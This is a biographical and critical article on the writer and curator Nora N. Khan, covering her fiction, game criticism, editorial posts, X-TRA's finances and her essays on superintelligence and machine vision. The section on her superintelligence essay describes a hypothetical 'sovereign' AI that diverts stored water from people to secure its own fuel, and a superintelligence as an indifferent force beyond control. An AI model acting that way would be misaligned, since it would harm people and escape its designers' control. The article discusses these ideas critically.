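# Nora N. Khan: career as a writer, editor, curator and teacher of art and technology

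## Who is Nora N. Khan, and how did she come to write about technology?

Nora N. Khan is an American critic, essayist and curator who writes about software and the art made with it. Her best-known works are the essay "Towards a Poetics of Artificial Superintelligence" (2015) and the short book *Seeing, Naming, Knowing* (2019), which is about cameras and the programs that interpret what they record. The essay is in print in ten languages, according to her official biography. Khan trained as a fiction writer, and her degrees are unrelated to computers.

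Khan works in digital art, which is art made with or about software, networks and computer-generated images. Machine vision is software that detects, labels and sorts what appears in images or video. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the most capable people in every field.

### Harvard and Iowa

Khan graduated from Harvard in 2005 with a BA in English. Her thesis, a historical novel called *One*, written under the novelist Jamaica Kincaid, won two prizes for undergraduate theses, the Thomas Hoopes and the Edward Eager. As a student she also taught creative writing to men in the Suffolk County prison, and eventually helped lead the programme. The details of her degree and thesis come from a CV that Khan drew up in January 2019, which is the fullest account of her early years and the only source for a couple of her jobs.

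She then attended the Iowa Writers' Workshop, the University of Iowa's graduate programme for writers, and received an MFA in fiction in 2008. Marilynne Robinson, Elizabeth McCracken and Jonathan Ames sat on the committee for her thesis, a story collection called "The Quarry". An Iowa Arts Fellowship supported her. Her CV lists the fellowship for two years, but the *Teaching Appointments* page of her current website lists it for only the first.

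The title story appeared in the journal *Hunger Mountain* in 2008 and won its Howard Frank Mosher prize for short fiction. "Black" followed in 2009 on the website of the literary journal *Conjunctions*, then "Gunn" in *American Literary Review* in 2011 (a runner-up in the journal's 2010 contest) and "Cardinal" in *Conjunctions* in 2013. In a note on "Gunn", Khan (2011) wrote that she wanted to explore how people agree to believe in an idea or a place together to feel less alone. That interest is close to the subject of *Fear Indexing the X-Files* (2017), her later book with Steven Warwick on online conspiracy theories and fan forums.

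Khan did not remember Iowa fondly. In *Peer Review*, an interview with Braunschweiler (2017) for the website The Creative Independent, she recalled arriving at 23 with experimental stories that had no plot, characters or structure, and being told she had not yet earned the right to write them. So she learned the parts of a conventional story and why each is necessary before looking for ways to bend them. She said fiction is "programmatic, too". She also disliked the idea of the writer as a man alone in a cabin perfecting his craft. She wanted to work among other people, which she found more often in experimental music and art.

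"Cardinal" is the last story on Khan's CV that appeared in a literary journal. Both fiction entries for 2014 are texts for art exhibitions: "Joan of Arc", for a group show in Stockholm, and "Diary of a Surveillance Worker", for a London show by the artist Yuri Pattison. In 2016 she wrote another piece of fiction for Pattison, "Commons", about the psychology of Silicon Valley offices. She kept writing fiction, but now for galleries, where the artists were working on technology.

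### Video games

According to her CV, Khan was web editor of *Kill Screen*, a magazine that treated video games as culture worth arguing over, in 2009 and 2010. No other record of the editorship has turned up, but her writing for the magazine is easier to trace, and she lists ten pieces between 2009 and 2014.

Khan's piece on *Grand Theft Auto V* first ran in September 2013 (Kill Screen, 2013), though her CV dates it 2014, possibly because the magazine's page is a repost. She had by then finished every mission, over six days and more than fifty hours. Early in the piece, she says that she has played as big men with guns since she was ten, when she installed *Doom* without her parents knowing, and that she thinks of playing the other gender as an exercise in empathy. That lets her set aside the main dispute over the game, its lack of playable women. She argues that art has no duty to present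 an ideal world and that a critic should judge a work by the rules it sets up.

Khan finds a trap for men beneath the rules of this game. The player controls three criminals in a copy of Los Angeles. Michael is a retired robber whose family despises him, Franklin is a young man who lives with his aunt and does repossession jobs, and Trevor is a killer who has settled among the trailer parks of the desert. Nearly everyone Michael knows shames him for something, and his therapy session ends just as he is about to say what frightens him. Before one heist the men choose wrestler, ape, monster or skull masks, and Khan wonders whether any of them would have liked a different kind of face. She argues that they turn to violence, the only expression their world allows them, because they cannot confront their failures. Possessions mean little in a game that replaces whatever the player destroys, and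 she doesn't mind wrecking a vintage car and a private jet. She values having the other two men's names in her character's phone.

Much of this is familiar literary criticism. She mentions Raskolnikov, reads Michael in much the same way, and takes most of her evidence from dialogue and scripted scenes. But when she writes about the masks and the wrecked jet, she is reading choices that designers built into a system, and asking what those choices leave a person able to do or to care about. A critic can't do this with a novel, because its reader never has to pick the mask. She also treats her own reactions as evidence. Long drives through the desert soothe her, then make her anxious about her life, and a cruel exchange between Michael and Trevor reminds her of one she had with a friend. The essay doesn't explain how the game's code works, but it is good on how the game affects someone who plays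 it for fifty hours. According to her CV, New York University's engineering school later used the essay in two writing courses.

Khan later told Bellini (2022), in *Plants in a Garden, Tended by Machines*, an interview in the magazine *Flash Art*, "I started writing through games." The novel was published in 2005, four years before her first *Kill Screen* piece, but her statement can still be true. She had already told Braunschweiler that years of play taught her to picture how people interact as if in a simulation, a model set running to show how people or things might behave. On that account, games shaped how she thought about stories well before she reviewed any. She also seems to have been good at them. She was briefly world-ranked in *StarCraft* and *Mortal Kombat 9*, according to NYRA's *Nora N. Khan*, a contributor's note.

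### Harvard Business School and Dædalus

Khan's main jobs in these years were at Brafton, a Boston company where she wrote news content in 2011, and then at Harvard Business School, where she was a research associate to Professor Nancy Koehn until 2014. At Harvard she worked on entrepreneurial leadership, educational innovation and emerging technologies. She was also head teaching assistant on Koehn's course about leadership from Henry V to Steve Jobs, for which she built the writing programme and marked up to 300 essays a semester. Nine of the ten *Kill Screen* pieces date from this period, so she was learning to write about games and companies at the same time.

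Khan told Braunschweiler that she wrote, at the school and elsewhere, about derivatives trading, the financial crisis, hedge funds and the foundations of Silicon Valley, and that this was one source of her liking for models and strategy. Writing about companies also taught her something that games had not, that no system is neutral. People build their values into a system, and it then shapes what other people can learn, whom they meet and how much they hope for, so somebody has to ask whose values those are.

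This is slightly at odds with the *Grand Theft Auto* essay, in which she had asked critics to take an invented world on its own terms. The two positions are compatible if games and financial markets are different kinds of thing, and they clearly differ in one way, since a player can switch a game off. But her later subjects are harder to classify. An artwork that runs on commercial software is both an invented world and a company's product, so a critic who holds both views has to decide each time which way to treat it.

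From 2015 to 2016 Khan was senior editorial associate at *Dædalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Her CV is the only source for this job, as it is for the *Kill Screen* editorship. She was already writing about digital art on the side, mostly for Rhizome, a digital art organisation at the New Museum in New York. Khan lists eight essays for 2015, on subjects including software assistants, music sold through blockchains and Lawrence Lek's simulated buildings. One of the eight is the superintelligence essay, which made her reputation in AI.

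Khan has given several reasons for her interest in technology. She told Bellini that she has always wanted to write about what she does not quite understand, and that software and machine learning (programs that pick up patterns from examples) produce forms nobody has seen before. People who build such systems also end up publicly debating basic questions of philosophy, such as what it means to be human. In 2017 she gave Braunschweiler an answer that had more to do with craft, saying that she loves poetry, especially Emily Dickinson's, more than fiction and is drawn to experiences for which she lacks good language. A vivid image is then a way to describe something unknown. I think this explains her choice of subject better than the business school does, since plenty of research associates study Silicon Valley without wanting to find metaphors for it.

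### The Thoma award and Eyebeam

In May 2016 the Thoma Foundation gave Khan one of its two Arts Writing Awards in Digital Art. Digital Art News' *Thoma Foundation Gives Arts Writing Awards to Christiane Paul and Nora Khan* (2016) reported that the other went to the curator and scholar Christiane Paul, and that this was the second time the foundation had made the awards. Khan won $20,000 as an emerging writer. The money comes without restrictions, according to Artdaily's *Thoma Foundation announces recipients of Arts Writing Awards in Digital Art*, an article on a later round, so a winner can spend it on time to write.

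The same year she won a research residency at Eyebeam, a centre for art and technology in Brooklyn, and moved to New York for it. Khan says there were more than 450 applicants, with the theorist Benjamin Bratton and Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research as jurors. transmediale's *Nora N. Khan*, a speaker's biography for the Berlin media-art festival, gives her topic there as the history of computerised poetry, bots and simulations. CTM Festival's *Nora Khan*, a biography for another Berlin festival, lists the residency as running until October 2017.

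Six of the eight essays Khan lists for 2015 were for Rhizome, compared with only one of the fourteen she lists for 2016 and 2017. The others appeared in publications including *The Village Voice*, *Art in America*, *Mousse* and *Flash Art*, and nearly all concern artists or technology. The award and the residency probably contributed to this change, though it is hard to say how much. The end of her *Dædalus* job in 2016 must also have freed time, and her essay on superintelligence was already out when the Thoma jurors chose her.

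Her own and others' descriptions of her changed more slowly. In late 2017 the journal Glass Bead still introduced her as a writer of fiction and criticism. Khan calls herself "Writer, Criticism" at the top of her January 2019 CV. Her current biography describes her as a critic, essayist, curator, editor and educator. It no longer mentions her stories but still includes the Iowa fellowship.

### Main posts, 2009–2026

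The table combines Khan's CV, for posts up to 2018, with three lists on her current website: her teaching list, *Books and Publications*, and *words gathering others*, which covers exhibitions. None of these includes her directorship of Project X. The evidence for that is *Common Ground*, a June 2022 event notice from The Brooklyn Rail.

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 2009–2010 | Web editor, *Kill Screen* |
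| 2011–2014 | Research associate, Harvard Business School |
| 2014–2021 | Editor in several roles, Rhizome |
| 2015–2016 | Senior editorial associate, *Dædalus* |
| 2016–2017 | Research resident, Eyebeam |
| 2018 | Adjunct assistant professor, Hunter College, New York |
| 2018–2021 | Critic, later listed as professor, Rhode Island School of Design |
| 2019–2020 | Curator of *Manual Override*, The Shed, New York |
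| 2021 | Editor-in-residence, *Topical Cream* |
| 2021–2022 | Guest editor, *HOLO* |
| 2022 | Executive director, Project X, publisher of the art journal *X-TRA* |
| 2024 | Co-curator, Biennale de l'Image en Mouvement, Geneva |
| 2024–2025 | Arts Council Professor, University of California, Los Angeles |
| 2025 | Professor of history and theory, SCI-Arc, Los Angeles |
| 2026 | Affiliated professor, University of California, Santa Cruz |
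| 2026 | Member of the curatorial team, Counterpublic triennial, St. Louis |

Khan's CV and the website give different dates for her work at Rhizome. According to the CV, she became a contributing editor in 2015 and was acting editor from 2017 to 2018. According to the website, she started in 2014 and was acting editor only in 2017. The earlier start looks right, because elsewhere on the CV she dates her work with Rhizome's writers from 2014. Her Rhode Island title also differs between sources. It is "Critic" on the CV, which she wrote while she held the job, and "Professor" on her later teaching list. SCI-Arc's faculty page also uses "professor", but faculty biographies are usually based on the teacher's own text, so the page is weak support for that title.

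## What has she done as an editor and magazine critic?

Khan's longest editorial connection is with Rhizome, where she went from contributor to acting editor in about three years. She later guest-edited an issue of *HOLO*, a magazine about art, science and technology, and ran the foundation behind the Los Angeles art journal *X-TRA*. Meanwhile, she wrote for art magazines, often about artists she worked with.

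### Rhizome

Rhizome commissions and exhibits digital art and publishes writing about it. Khan published her first two pieces there in 2014, both with the critic and musician DeForrest Brown, Jr. One was a speculative playlist and the other was about the "infected media" of the artist James Hoff.

In 2015, the year she became a contributing editor, Rhizome commissioned "Futures Along the Blockchain" from her. Khan wrote a history of cryptocurrency and a speculative case for using blockchains, the shared ledgers that record its transactions, to distribute digital art and music. Her text became the basis of an open website where other people could add annotations, which Rhizome launched at the New Museum that October. The format suited Khan, who disliked the idea of the writer alone in a cabin.

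In *Announcing Nora Khan as Acting Editor* (2017), Rhizome said that September that she would develop the blog and its readership and keep bringing on new writers. Its editorial manager, Kaela Noel, was due to return in January 2018, so the post appears to have been cover for about four months. Khan's CV lists her as special projects editor from 2018.

Khan's website lists her as an editor at Rhizome from 2014 to 2021, but her responsibilities changed considerably over those years. Aria Dean, who had joined in 2016 as an assistant curator, became "Editor and Curator" at the end of 2019, according to Rhizome's staff notice *Announcing*. Dean therefore held the main editorial title for the last part of Khan's time there.

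Khan lists her Rhizome work on her CV both as a job and under the teaching of writing. In the fuller second entry, she describes commissioning new and established critics and working with them over many months, especially those trying hybrid forms that drew on fiction, poetry, games and systems design. She explains that art writers come to the subject with very different theoretical backgrounds and skills, so the editor has to keep teaching the craft. She wanted each writer to develop a voice that was "accessible but experimental, rooted in theory".

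This is her own description, and no account by a writer she edited has turned up to compare with it, but it matches the duties Rhizome gave her. The two parts of the job may have conflicted, though, because a blog usually gains readers by publishing often, and an editor who spends months on one essay can't publish many.

### "What's To Be Done?"

Her largest project for Rhizome was "What's To Be Done?", a 2018 print magazine. It marked the tenth anniversary of Seven on Seven, Rhizome's annual event pairing artists with technologists to make something together. Khan managed and produced the magazine with the designer Richard Turley and the advertising agency Wieden+Kennedy.

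She interviewed seven people for it, among them the film-maker Miranda July, the artist Martine Syms and the software engineer Tracy Chou. She also commissioned annotated code from the writer and programmer Paul Ford, and surveyed hundreds of readers about their digital lives. This mixture is close to what she asked of her writers. The annotated code is a kind of close reading, and the survey included people who were neither artists nor engineers.

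Khan's most widely circulated interview was with Fred Turner, a Stanford historian of Silicon Valley's culture. The magazine *032c* reprinted it under the headline "Silicon Valley Thinks Politics Doesn't Exist". Khan probably sought him out because writing about companies had convinced her that people build their values into systems, and people who believe their industry has no politics are unlikely to look for those values in its products.

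Turley and Wieden+Kennedy worked on the next year's publication too, this time with Dean. They pasted images and ideas from the 2019 event around the city instead of printing a magazine.

### Reviews and the artists she knew

Khan says she has written more than 150 features, essays, interviews and long reviews in fifteen years. Most are about art, but "Defend and Protect", written for *California Sunday* in 2017, is about the long-range acoustic device, a very loud speaker that police forces have used on crowds. In 2018 she wrote for *Garage* about Lil' Miquela, a computer-generated Instagram influencer.

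Three pieces from 2017 and 2018 show some of her range as an art critic. "No Safe Mode", in *Flash Art*, is about a single work by Sondra Perry, *Graft and Ash for a Three Monitor Workstation*. Safe mode is the stripped-down state in which a faulty computer can still start, so the title describes a system without one. "Light Play", in *Mousse*, surveys artists who use augmented reality, which lays computer-generated images over a view of the real world. She interviewed Syms, Meriem Bennani and Ian Cheng for it. The subtitle describes the technique as "deepening narrative". "Frame, Frame, Frame", the *Flash Art* cover story for September and October 2018, is about a retrospective in Buffalo of the experimental film-maker and musician Tony Conrad.

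Khan had continuing working relationships with all of these artists except Conrad, who died in 2016. That year she wrote about an app of Cheng's for Rhizome, praising its resistance to "digital smoothness", and gave a talk on his simulations at the Whitney Museum. The *Mousse* interview followed in 2017. In 2018 she contributed an essay to his book *Emissaries Guide to Worlding* and appeared in conversation with him at the Serpentine Galleries in London. A year after the *Flash Art* piece with Perry, Khan wrote two texts for the catalogue of Perry's Serpentine exhibition and made an installation with Perry and two other artists. She reviewed Bennani's phone videos for *The Village Voice* before interviewing her.

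A newspaper would probably call this a conflict of interest. The art press is more relaxed about it, and exhibition organizers openly commission and pay for catalogue essays. Readers get a critic who has followed an artist's thinking for several years, which matters with software that behaves differently each time it runs, but they have less assurance that she would tell them if the new work was bad. This is less of a concern with Perry, because Khan had published her view before the two made anything together. By 2018, though, she could no longer review either Perry or Cheng as an outsider.

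She also worried that computation, and utopian faith in it, were making criticism less rigorous. In 2018 she began a series of conversations on the subject with the critic Mike Pepi for the podcast of Momus, an online art magazine. Momus lists her as a podcast guest from that August.

### *Fear Indexing the X-Files*

Khan's first book was also a collaboration, written with the musician and artist Steven Warwick. The New York press Primary Information published the short book, *Fear Indexing the X-Files*, in the summer of 2017. It starts from *The X-Files*, the 1990s television series in which two FBI agents investigate aliens, monsters and government cover-ups.

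According to HOLO, the two authors watched the entire series and considered its various phobias. Khan's own summary instead emphasises online conspiracy theories and the culture of fan forums. The two descriptions are compatible, because a programme that sorts fears into weekly episodes gives its viewers a shared list of things to be afraid of, which they can discuss and add to on a forum.

The authors treated the book partly as a script, reading and performing it at the CTM Festival in Berlin in 2017 and presenting it in Chicago the same year. In 2018 the Naughton Gallery in Belfast included it in the exhibition *Speculative Skins*.

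### HOLO, Topical Cream and Momus

Khan joined *HOLO* in February 2021 as the first guest editor of its print edition, which the magazine rebuilt that year as an annual with a different guest editor for each issue. The guest editor sets the questions, works with a research partner and invites people to respond. Khan won the post with a proposal answering a private call that *HOLO* circulated among writers and editors it liked.

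Khan's proposal started with the question of how to speak about technology "as reflection of anxieties", a phrase that could also describe the *X-Files* book. In her division of labour, journalists reveal how a system works, artists investigate the logic of machine learning, and critics narrate what the others have revealed. On this view the critic has a modest role, coming last and depending on other people's findings. It is an odd role for Khan to assign, given how often she has worked beside artists while they were still making their work.

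The issue appeared as *Mirror Stage: Between Computability and Its Opposite*. Its subtitle refers to a subject of much of her current work, the kinds of knowledge that no program can compute. Khan calls the issue "well-received" on her website, which also reproduces a lecture introduction in which the scholar Ishan Pal Singh describes it as a touchstone. Khan and Singh both had reason to praise the issue, so their comments are evidence that people in her field know it, but not of how many people read it.

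Khan was also editor-in-residence at Topical Cream, a New York arts organisation that supports women and gender-nonconforming artists. Some accounts date this to 2022, but she lists it under 2021. The earlier date is more likely, because *X-TRA* already included the post among her past editorial roles in March 2022. No list of what she commissioned there has turned up.

Her work with young critics from the same period is better documented. From May 2021 to May 2022, she, Rahel Aima and Jessica Lynne were the three mentors on the Momus Critical Writing Fellowship. The three fellows were Arushi Vats, Simon Wu and Eugene Yiu Nam Cheung. Khan was already interested in supporting young critics in 2018, when she was preparing an essay for Momus on informal support networks for young critics of colour.

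### Project X and *X-TRA*

A group of Los Angeles artists started *X-TRA* in 1997 because they thought the local press published too little serious discussion of art. Co-founder Ellen Birrell recalled it as "a wild idea over studio lunches among artists". The journal became the city's longest-running contemporary art journal. Its editorial board of artists, critics and teachers had no hierarchy and chose the contents by debate, and at least two editors worked on every accepted piece. The Project X Foundation for Art and Criticism, a non-profit that dates from 2002, published the journal and raised its funds.

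The foundation was already under strain when Khan arrived. It had cut the journal from four print issues a year to two (X-TRA, 2020). Shana Lutker, the founding executive director, left in 2021 after 17 years with the organisation. In *A Farewell to our Executive Director*, Jeff Beall, then the foundation's president, announced a "transitional period" of self-assessment to make the organisation sustainable and more diverse. He described Lutker's job as daily management plus "never-ending" fundraising.

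X-TRA's *Welcoming our new Executive Director* (2022) announced Khan as the magazine's new executive director on 1 March 2022, and she started that week. Khan said she wanted to create a sustainable future for the work of writers and artists, and to protect the health and reach of journals like *X-TRA* as space for criticism in print shrank. Beall hoped she would make *X-TRA* a model for mentoring young critics, and considered her closeness to artists a qualification.

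The mentoring came first. In the autumn X-TRA (2022) advertised a paid Editorial Fellowship that gave one writer a seat on the editorial board for a year. The fellow would help choose the contents, edit several pieces with guidance and write one. The stipend was $12,000 for about 20 hours a month, or roughly $50 an hour. The board gave priority to writers from ethnic minorities and to LGBTQIA writers, and admitted that its own membership did not yet reflect the city. X-TRA didn't credit Khan with the idea in the advertisement, but the fellowship closely resembles what Beall had hired her to do.

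The first fellow was Allison Noelle Conner, whom X-TRA (2023) introduced that February at a party in its new office in the Granada Buildings. In *X MARKS THE SPOT* (2022), an announcement from Khan's second month, X-TRA had promised a new home open to the public and easier access to back issues. Conner is now an editor at Momus, so the only fellowship known to have run did help to produce an editor.

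Khan's influence on the contents is harder to see. The subjects of X-TRA's *Volume 24, Number 1* (2022), from July, seem close to her interests. It has a work by Martine Syms on the cover, a review of an exhibition about being human in the age of AI, and another of *All Light, Everywhere*, a documentary about cameras and policing. But the board chose the articles, some of the writers had probably begun work on this spring issue before she arrived, and Syms had written for an *X-TRA* series under Lutker. X-TRA's *Volume 24, Number 2* (2022), which came out in November, has no obvious technology theme. Its subjects include the performance artist Ron Athey and the tapestry of Picasso's *Guernica* at the United Nations.

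### The end of *X-TRA*

The foundation's tax filings show more of what changed. The revenue and expenses for 2024 below come from Cause IQ's *Project X Foundation for Art and Criticism*. All other figures come from Siviq's digest of the filings, also titled *Project X Foundation for Art and Criticism*.

| Year to June | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
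| 2021 | $212,034 | $174,591 | $37,443 | $130,743 |
| 2022 | $166,253 | $203,712 | −$37,459 | $93,284 |
| 2023 | $400,173 | $449,505 | −$49,332 | $43,952 |
| 2024 | $145,858 | $200,810 | −$54,952 | −$11,000 |
| 2025 | $20,315 | $11,170 | $9,145 | −$1,855 |

In the year to June 2023, which began four months after Khan took over, the foundation's revenue more than doubled, to well above that of any other year since 2011. Government grants made up about a third of it. Spending rose by a larger dollar amount, so the foundation still lost money and used up about half of its reserves. The following year, revenue fell by nearly two-thirds. The filings don't show who won which grant, and a board had to approve the spending, so neither the rise in revenue nor the spending can be attributed entirely to Khan.

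On 1 October 2023, X-TRA (2023) appealed for $25,000 by the end of the month, a sum donors had promised to match. Less than seven weeks later, the foundation announced its "painful decision to discontinue" the journal in X-TRA's *Volume 25, number 2* (2023). The last issue came out in 2024, online and on black-and-white newsprint. In their farewell, *Dear Reader*, Birrell, Choksi and colleagues (2024) wrote that the work had never been comfortable or easy, and asked whether readers would take it on.

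Khan's departure date is uncertain. The latest dated record of her in the post is the filing for the year to June 2023, which lists her as executive director at 30 hours a week, according to Intellispect's *Project X Foundation For Art And Criticism*. Such filings include officers who served for only part of a year, so she may have left before June. A copy of a Wikipedia article gives 2023 as the year she left, which is consistent with the filing, but no announcement confirming it or public reason for her departure has turned up. The editors' farewell mentions neither her nor Lutker.

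The foundation still formally exists. In the year to June 2025 it had three officers, all unpaid, and Khan was not one of them. Its remaining task is the archive, which holds work by more than 530 artists and writers. X-TRA is asking for donations to keep the archive free to read online.

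## What does she argue about AI and machine vision?

Khan's two best-known works take different views of AI. She treats a future machine as a force that people can track but not control in the superintelligence essay, while in *Seeing, Naming, Knowing* she describes cameras and image software as the work of people who could have built them differently.

### "Towards a Poetics of Artificial Superintelligence"

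Khan begins *Towards a Poetics of Artificial Superintelligence* with the poet Jackie Wang's visit to the UFO museum in Roswell. Wang found the aliens there disappointing because they had two legs, two eyes and a mouth. An alien could look like anything, Wang wrote, yet people start from the human body and alter the proportions. Wang instead imagined an alien that has the consciousness of fungus, dies every night and comes back in the morning. Khan thinks people are as unimaginative about AI as they are about aliens.

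She next draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) is about how such a machine might arise and what could go wrong. Bostrom warns against anthropomorphism, or describing something nonhuman as if it had human motives or form. It leads to unfounded expectations about how fast an AI would improve, what it would want and what it could do. Someone who pictures a brilliant colleague may expect the machine to feel pity or to stop at a reasonable point, but there is no guarantee that it would do either.

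Khan concludes that people need other images before the machine exists. She suggests that metaphors suited to the danger could reduce the risk, because people who can picture a threat are better prepared for it. She compares better language to a flashlight in the dark, though she says it probably won't save anyone from being crushed.

The essay includes a glossary of nine such images. Bostrom had offered the hurricane to the journalist Ross Andersen as an example of something strong but indifferent. A hurricane evens out trapped heat and wrecks whatever is in its path, without hostility. Khan expects a mature superintelligence to pursue its final goal in the same way, so people are left to chart it and prepare.

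"Sovereign" is Bostrom's term for an AI with an open-ended mandate to act in the world over long periods. Khan imagines one that, during a drought, gives the stored water to plants and animals instead of people because they supply more of the fuel it needs. People could die without the machine having any malice towards them, and having built it would give them no special claim on it. The example is muddled, though, because the machine acts to secure its own fuel, while Khan has just described the sovereign as a judge looking for the fairest outcome.

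The swarm is many millions of minds joined into one intellect. There may be no single mind to bargain with, and a superintelligence could come from linking existing systems. The internet and humankind are among Khan's candidates.

The hurricane is the most memorable of the three but the least useful as a guide. People design AI, set its goals and test small versions first, and nobody does any of this with a hurricane. Starting from the hurricane assumes that control is impossible, which is the point in dispute. After mentioning the storm, Bostrom told Andersen that if an AI acts in the physical world, "you need to be very specific about the goals you give it", which is advice to a designer. Khan quotes this but builds her entry on the hurricane.

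In her defence, another entry, "scaffolding", describes programmers setting goals for a growing AI and managing it for as long as they can. She may mean the hurricane to describe only what happens if they fail. It would then be a fair picture of the danger, but not much help in avoiding it.

Khan also struggles to avoid human comparisons in her glossary. The architect, the sovereign, the agent and the search party are all human roles, and she gives even the hurricane a motivation. Bostrom's warning is a good reason to distrust human comparisons, but it doesn't show that other comparisons mislead less. Khan gives no case in which a better metaphor led to a better forecast.

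One student whose course assigned the essay complained more bluntly that non-technical people should find out how a technology works before looking for answers in poetry. The student admitted to skimming the essay and was mostly angry with the course, but Khan does take nearly all her technical content from Bostrom and says little about how anyone trains an AI. In 2015 she could fairly have replied that nobody had a technical description of a machine that didn't exist. She couldn't say the same of cameras, which already exist, and her 2019 book has much more about data and labelling.

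The essay first appeared in the London magazine *After Us* in September 2015. By 2020 it was available in Thai, Spanish and German, and Khan had revised it for the anthology *Atlas of Anomalous AI*. The Serpentine Galleries' Creative AI Lab included the new version in a reader, *Aesthetics of New AI* (Bunz, Khan and colleagues, 2020), and the Liverpool Biennial also republished it.

### Project Green Light and the machine eye

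In 2018 Khan received a fellowship through the Crossed Purposes Foundation's grant for art criticism, run with New York's School of Visual Arts and The Brooklyn Rail. The fellowship led to *Seeing, Naming, Knowing* (2019), an essay of nearly 20,000 words published by The Brooklyn Rail. She wrote much of it in Detroit.

The book opens under the flashing green lights of Project Green Light, a Detroit police programme. Owners of shops, petrol stations and other businesses buy a $4,000 camera that sends live video to a police crime centre. The police don't have enough staff to watch every feed, so they mostly store the footage and go back to it when they need evidence. Owners and customers say they feel safer. Standing below one of the lights, Khan straightens her back and smooths her hair without knowing whether an officer, a program or nobody is watching.

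Khan uses "machine eye" as a single metaphor for four kinds of system: large AI systems that draw on the public's personal pictures, face recognition, predictive policing that sorts people by type, and live maps that show people and what they are likely to do. The maps combine data from location tracking, number-plate readers and heat sensors.

Khan's main claim is that being watched badly matters less than the bad label that results. Suppose you stop at a liquor store one afternoon on the way to a Christmas party, then run to your car. A camera records a few seconds of this, but not the party, and software tags the clip "adult mid-day liquor store". Months later a prosecutor wants to place you near a crime, and the jury takes your running as a sign of guilt. You don't remember the visit and never thought you would need a witness. The tag could also reach an insurer or a lender, who decides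 you are a worse risk.

The tag in this story is accurate. An adult did leave a liquor store at midday, so better recognition software would not have helped. The harm comes from what the tag omits and from people who treat it as evidence of character. The harm can also last for years, because a stored tag doesn't fade as a shopkeeper's memory would.

Watching can also do harm without a wrong label. Khan cites Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union, who expects people under such cameras to monitor themselves constantly in case someone misreads them. She says she would gradually stop buying anything that might look bad. The chance of being labelled is enough to cause this harm. In another of her cases, police can arrest a driver with a suspended licence who is walking into a pharmacy for cough medicine, because a camera has read the number plate correctly. Since nothing was mislabelled,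 any objection must be to the watching or the penalty.

Khan is more persuasive on where labels come from. A machine-vision system learns from a training set, a collection of examples that people have labelled. According to Khan, 50,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, helped build ImageNet, a set of 14 million pictures. Her account of one such task works because the prejudice in it is her own. The task shows a smirking man in a Hawaiian shirt and asks whether he looks trustworthy, and she clicks "no" because he reminds her of untrustworthy people. She doesn't much mind until she imagines strangers anonymously judging her South Asian and Middle Eastern friends the same way.

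Predictive policing shows how a label can produce the evidence that seems to confirm it. The company PredPol adapted an earthquake forecasting method to police records. Officers go where the software sends them and make arrests there, and the software then uses the records of those arrests to send them back. Khan cites the reporter Caroline Haskins, who concluded that the software predicts where police will go, not where crime will happen. PredPol is better evidence than the liquor store because it was a real product.

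Some of the book describes older technology. Khan wrote in 2019 that even the best algorithms lacked common sense and could not form abstract concepts, and that software might detect a wave without knowing whether it was a greeting or a call for help. Models trained on both images and text can now describe a scene, answer questions about it and often use the surroundings to tell those two waves apart. This prevents some crude mistakes, but the clip would still leave out the Christmas party. A jury might also find a fluent paragraph about a suspect more persuasive than a four-word tag.

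Detroit's rules have changed too. In September 2019 the city's Board of Police Commissioners limited face recognition to still images in investigations of violent crimes and home invasions, and banned its use on live video. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after software wrongly matched him to a man in a shop's security video. Under the 2024 settlement of his lawsuit, Detroit police may not arrest anyone on a face-recognition match alone. His case supports Khan's argument better than her own example does, because officers treated the software's match as knowledge.

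### Critical seeing

Khan's remedy is critical seeing, which means questioning how an image has been named and framed while reading it. She suggests treating a labelled picture as a critic would treat an artwork, by asking who named it, whether the name is justified and who benefits from it. The viewer also asks how the picture is framed, who chose that frame and why, whether it is valid, and what assumptions about the subject it rests on.

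A juror in the liquor-store case could use these questions to ask what happened in the minutes before and after the clip, and how the prosecutor benefits from it. The questions are less useful against the insurer, whose software may set a price without anyone looking at the picture, and whose customer never sees the tag. Khan accepts that companies won't open their systems soon. She wonders whether designers could build a pause for reconsideration into machine learning, and imagines literary scholars and social scientists debating labels before anyone makes them final. She doesn't say who would appoint these people or how they would review 14 million pictures.

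The artist Trevor Paglen, whom she quotes at length, has a more basic objection to asking an art critic's questions about machine vision. In "Invisible Images" he argues that machines now make most images for other machines, with people rarely involved. He thinks that concepts such as representation and meaning, which come from pictures that people look at, produce blind spots and wild misreadings when critics apply them to machines.

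Khan mostly responds to engineers who hope for a training set without bias. She says nobody is ever seen perfectly, so it is better to ask for ways of seeing that are continually revised. A good example she gives is a paper whose researchers claimed to predict criminality from faces, using pictures of convicted criminals. Sharper photographs would not fix this method, because the software could only learn what convicted people look like.

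Khan's questions contain an implicit reply to Paglen. Most of them are about the people who chose the label, and those people exist however strangely the software works. His objection is a stronger argument against the phrase "machine eye", which suggests one viewer with one purpose. A shop's camera, a face database and a crime forecast can have different owners, and anyone challenging a decision has to know which owner to complain to.

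Ye (2024) is more hopeful than Khan about machine vision in *And Then the Hammer Broke*, which does not discuss her. Ye argues that building a machine vision system forces people to spell out what they want. For a weapon that targets an "enemy", somebody has to collect and label pictures of what an enemy looks like, which may make that person stop and think. Researchers also need many viewpoints to make a system accurate, so they have a technical reason to correct its distortions.

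One of Khan's stories counts against this. When a junior co-author presented a study of software that classified crimes as gang-related, the audience asked about the ethics, and he answered that he was just an engineer. Its builders had trained the software on earlier crime data and an old map of gang territory, so they could reuse other people's labels without having to spell out their own. Writing down a label may give someone a chance to ask Khan's questions, but, as Ye concedes, people can ignore the chance to reflect.

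The book also briefly cites Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, which Khan wrongly describes as belonging to Microsoft. Christiano had written that the question of which AI would be a good successor to humanity was among the most important in moral philosophy. Khan praises him for taking the strangeness of machines seriously but does not discuss his argument further.

### How her position changed

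In the book, Khan says that as an art critic she had long argued for the artistic and philosophical potential of AI, but as a critic of technology she had become "more tempered". She no longer thought people could pursue such ideas in isolation while companies and police used the same technology for mass surveillance. She calls her position constructivist, meaning that human desires and decisions shape every machine, however alien it looks. Machines, unlike hurricanes, therefore contain values that people can revise. She and Mike Pepi made a similar argument in Momus' *Art and Technology Criticism with Nora Khan and Mike Pepi*, insisting that tools are not separate from their makers.

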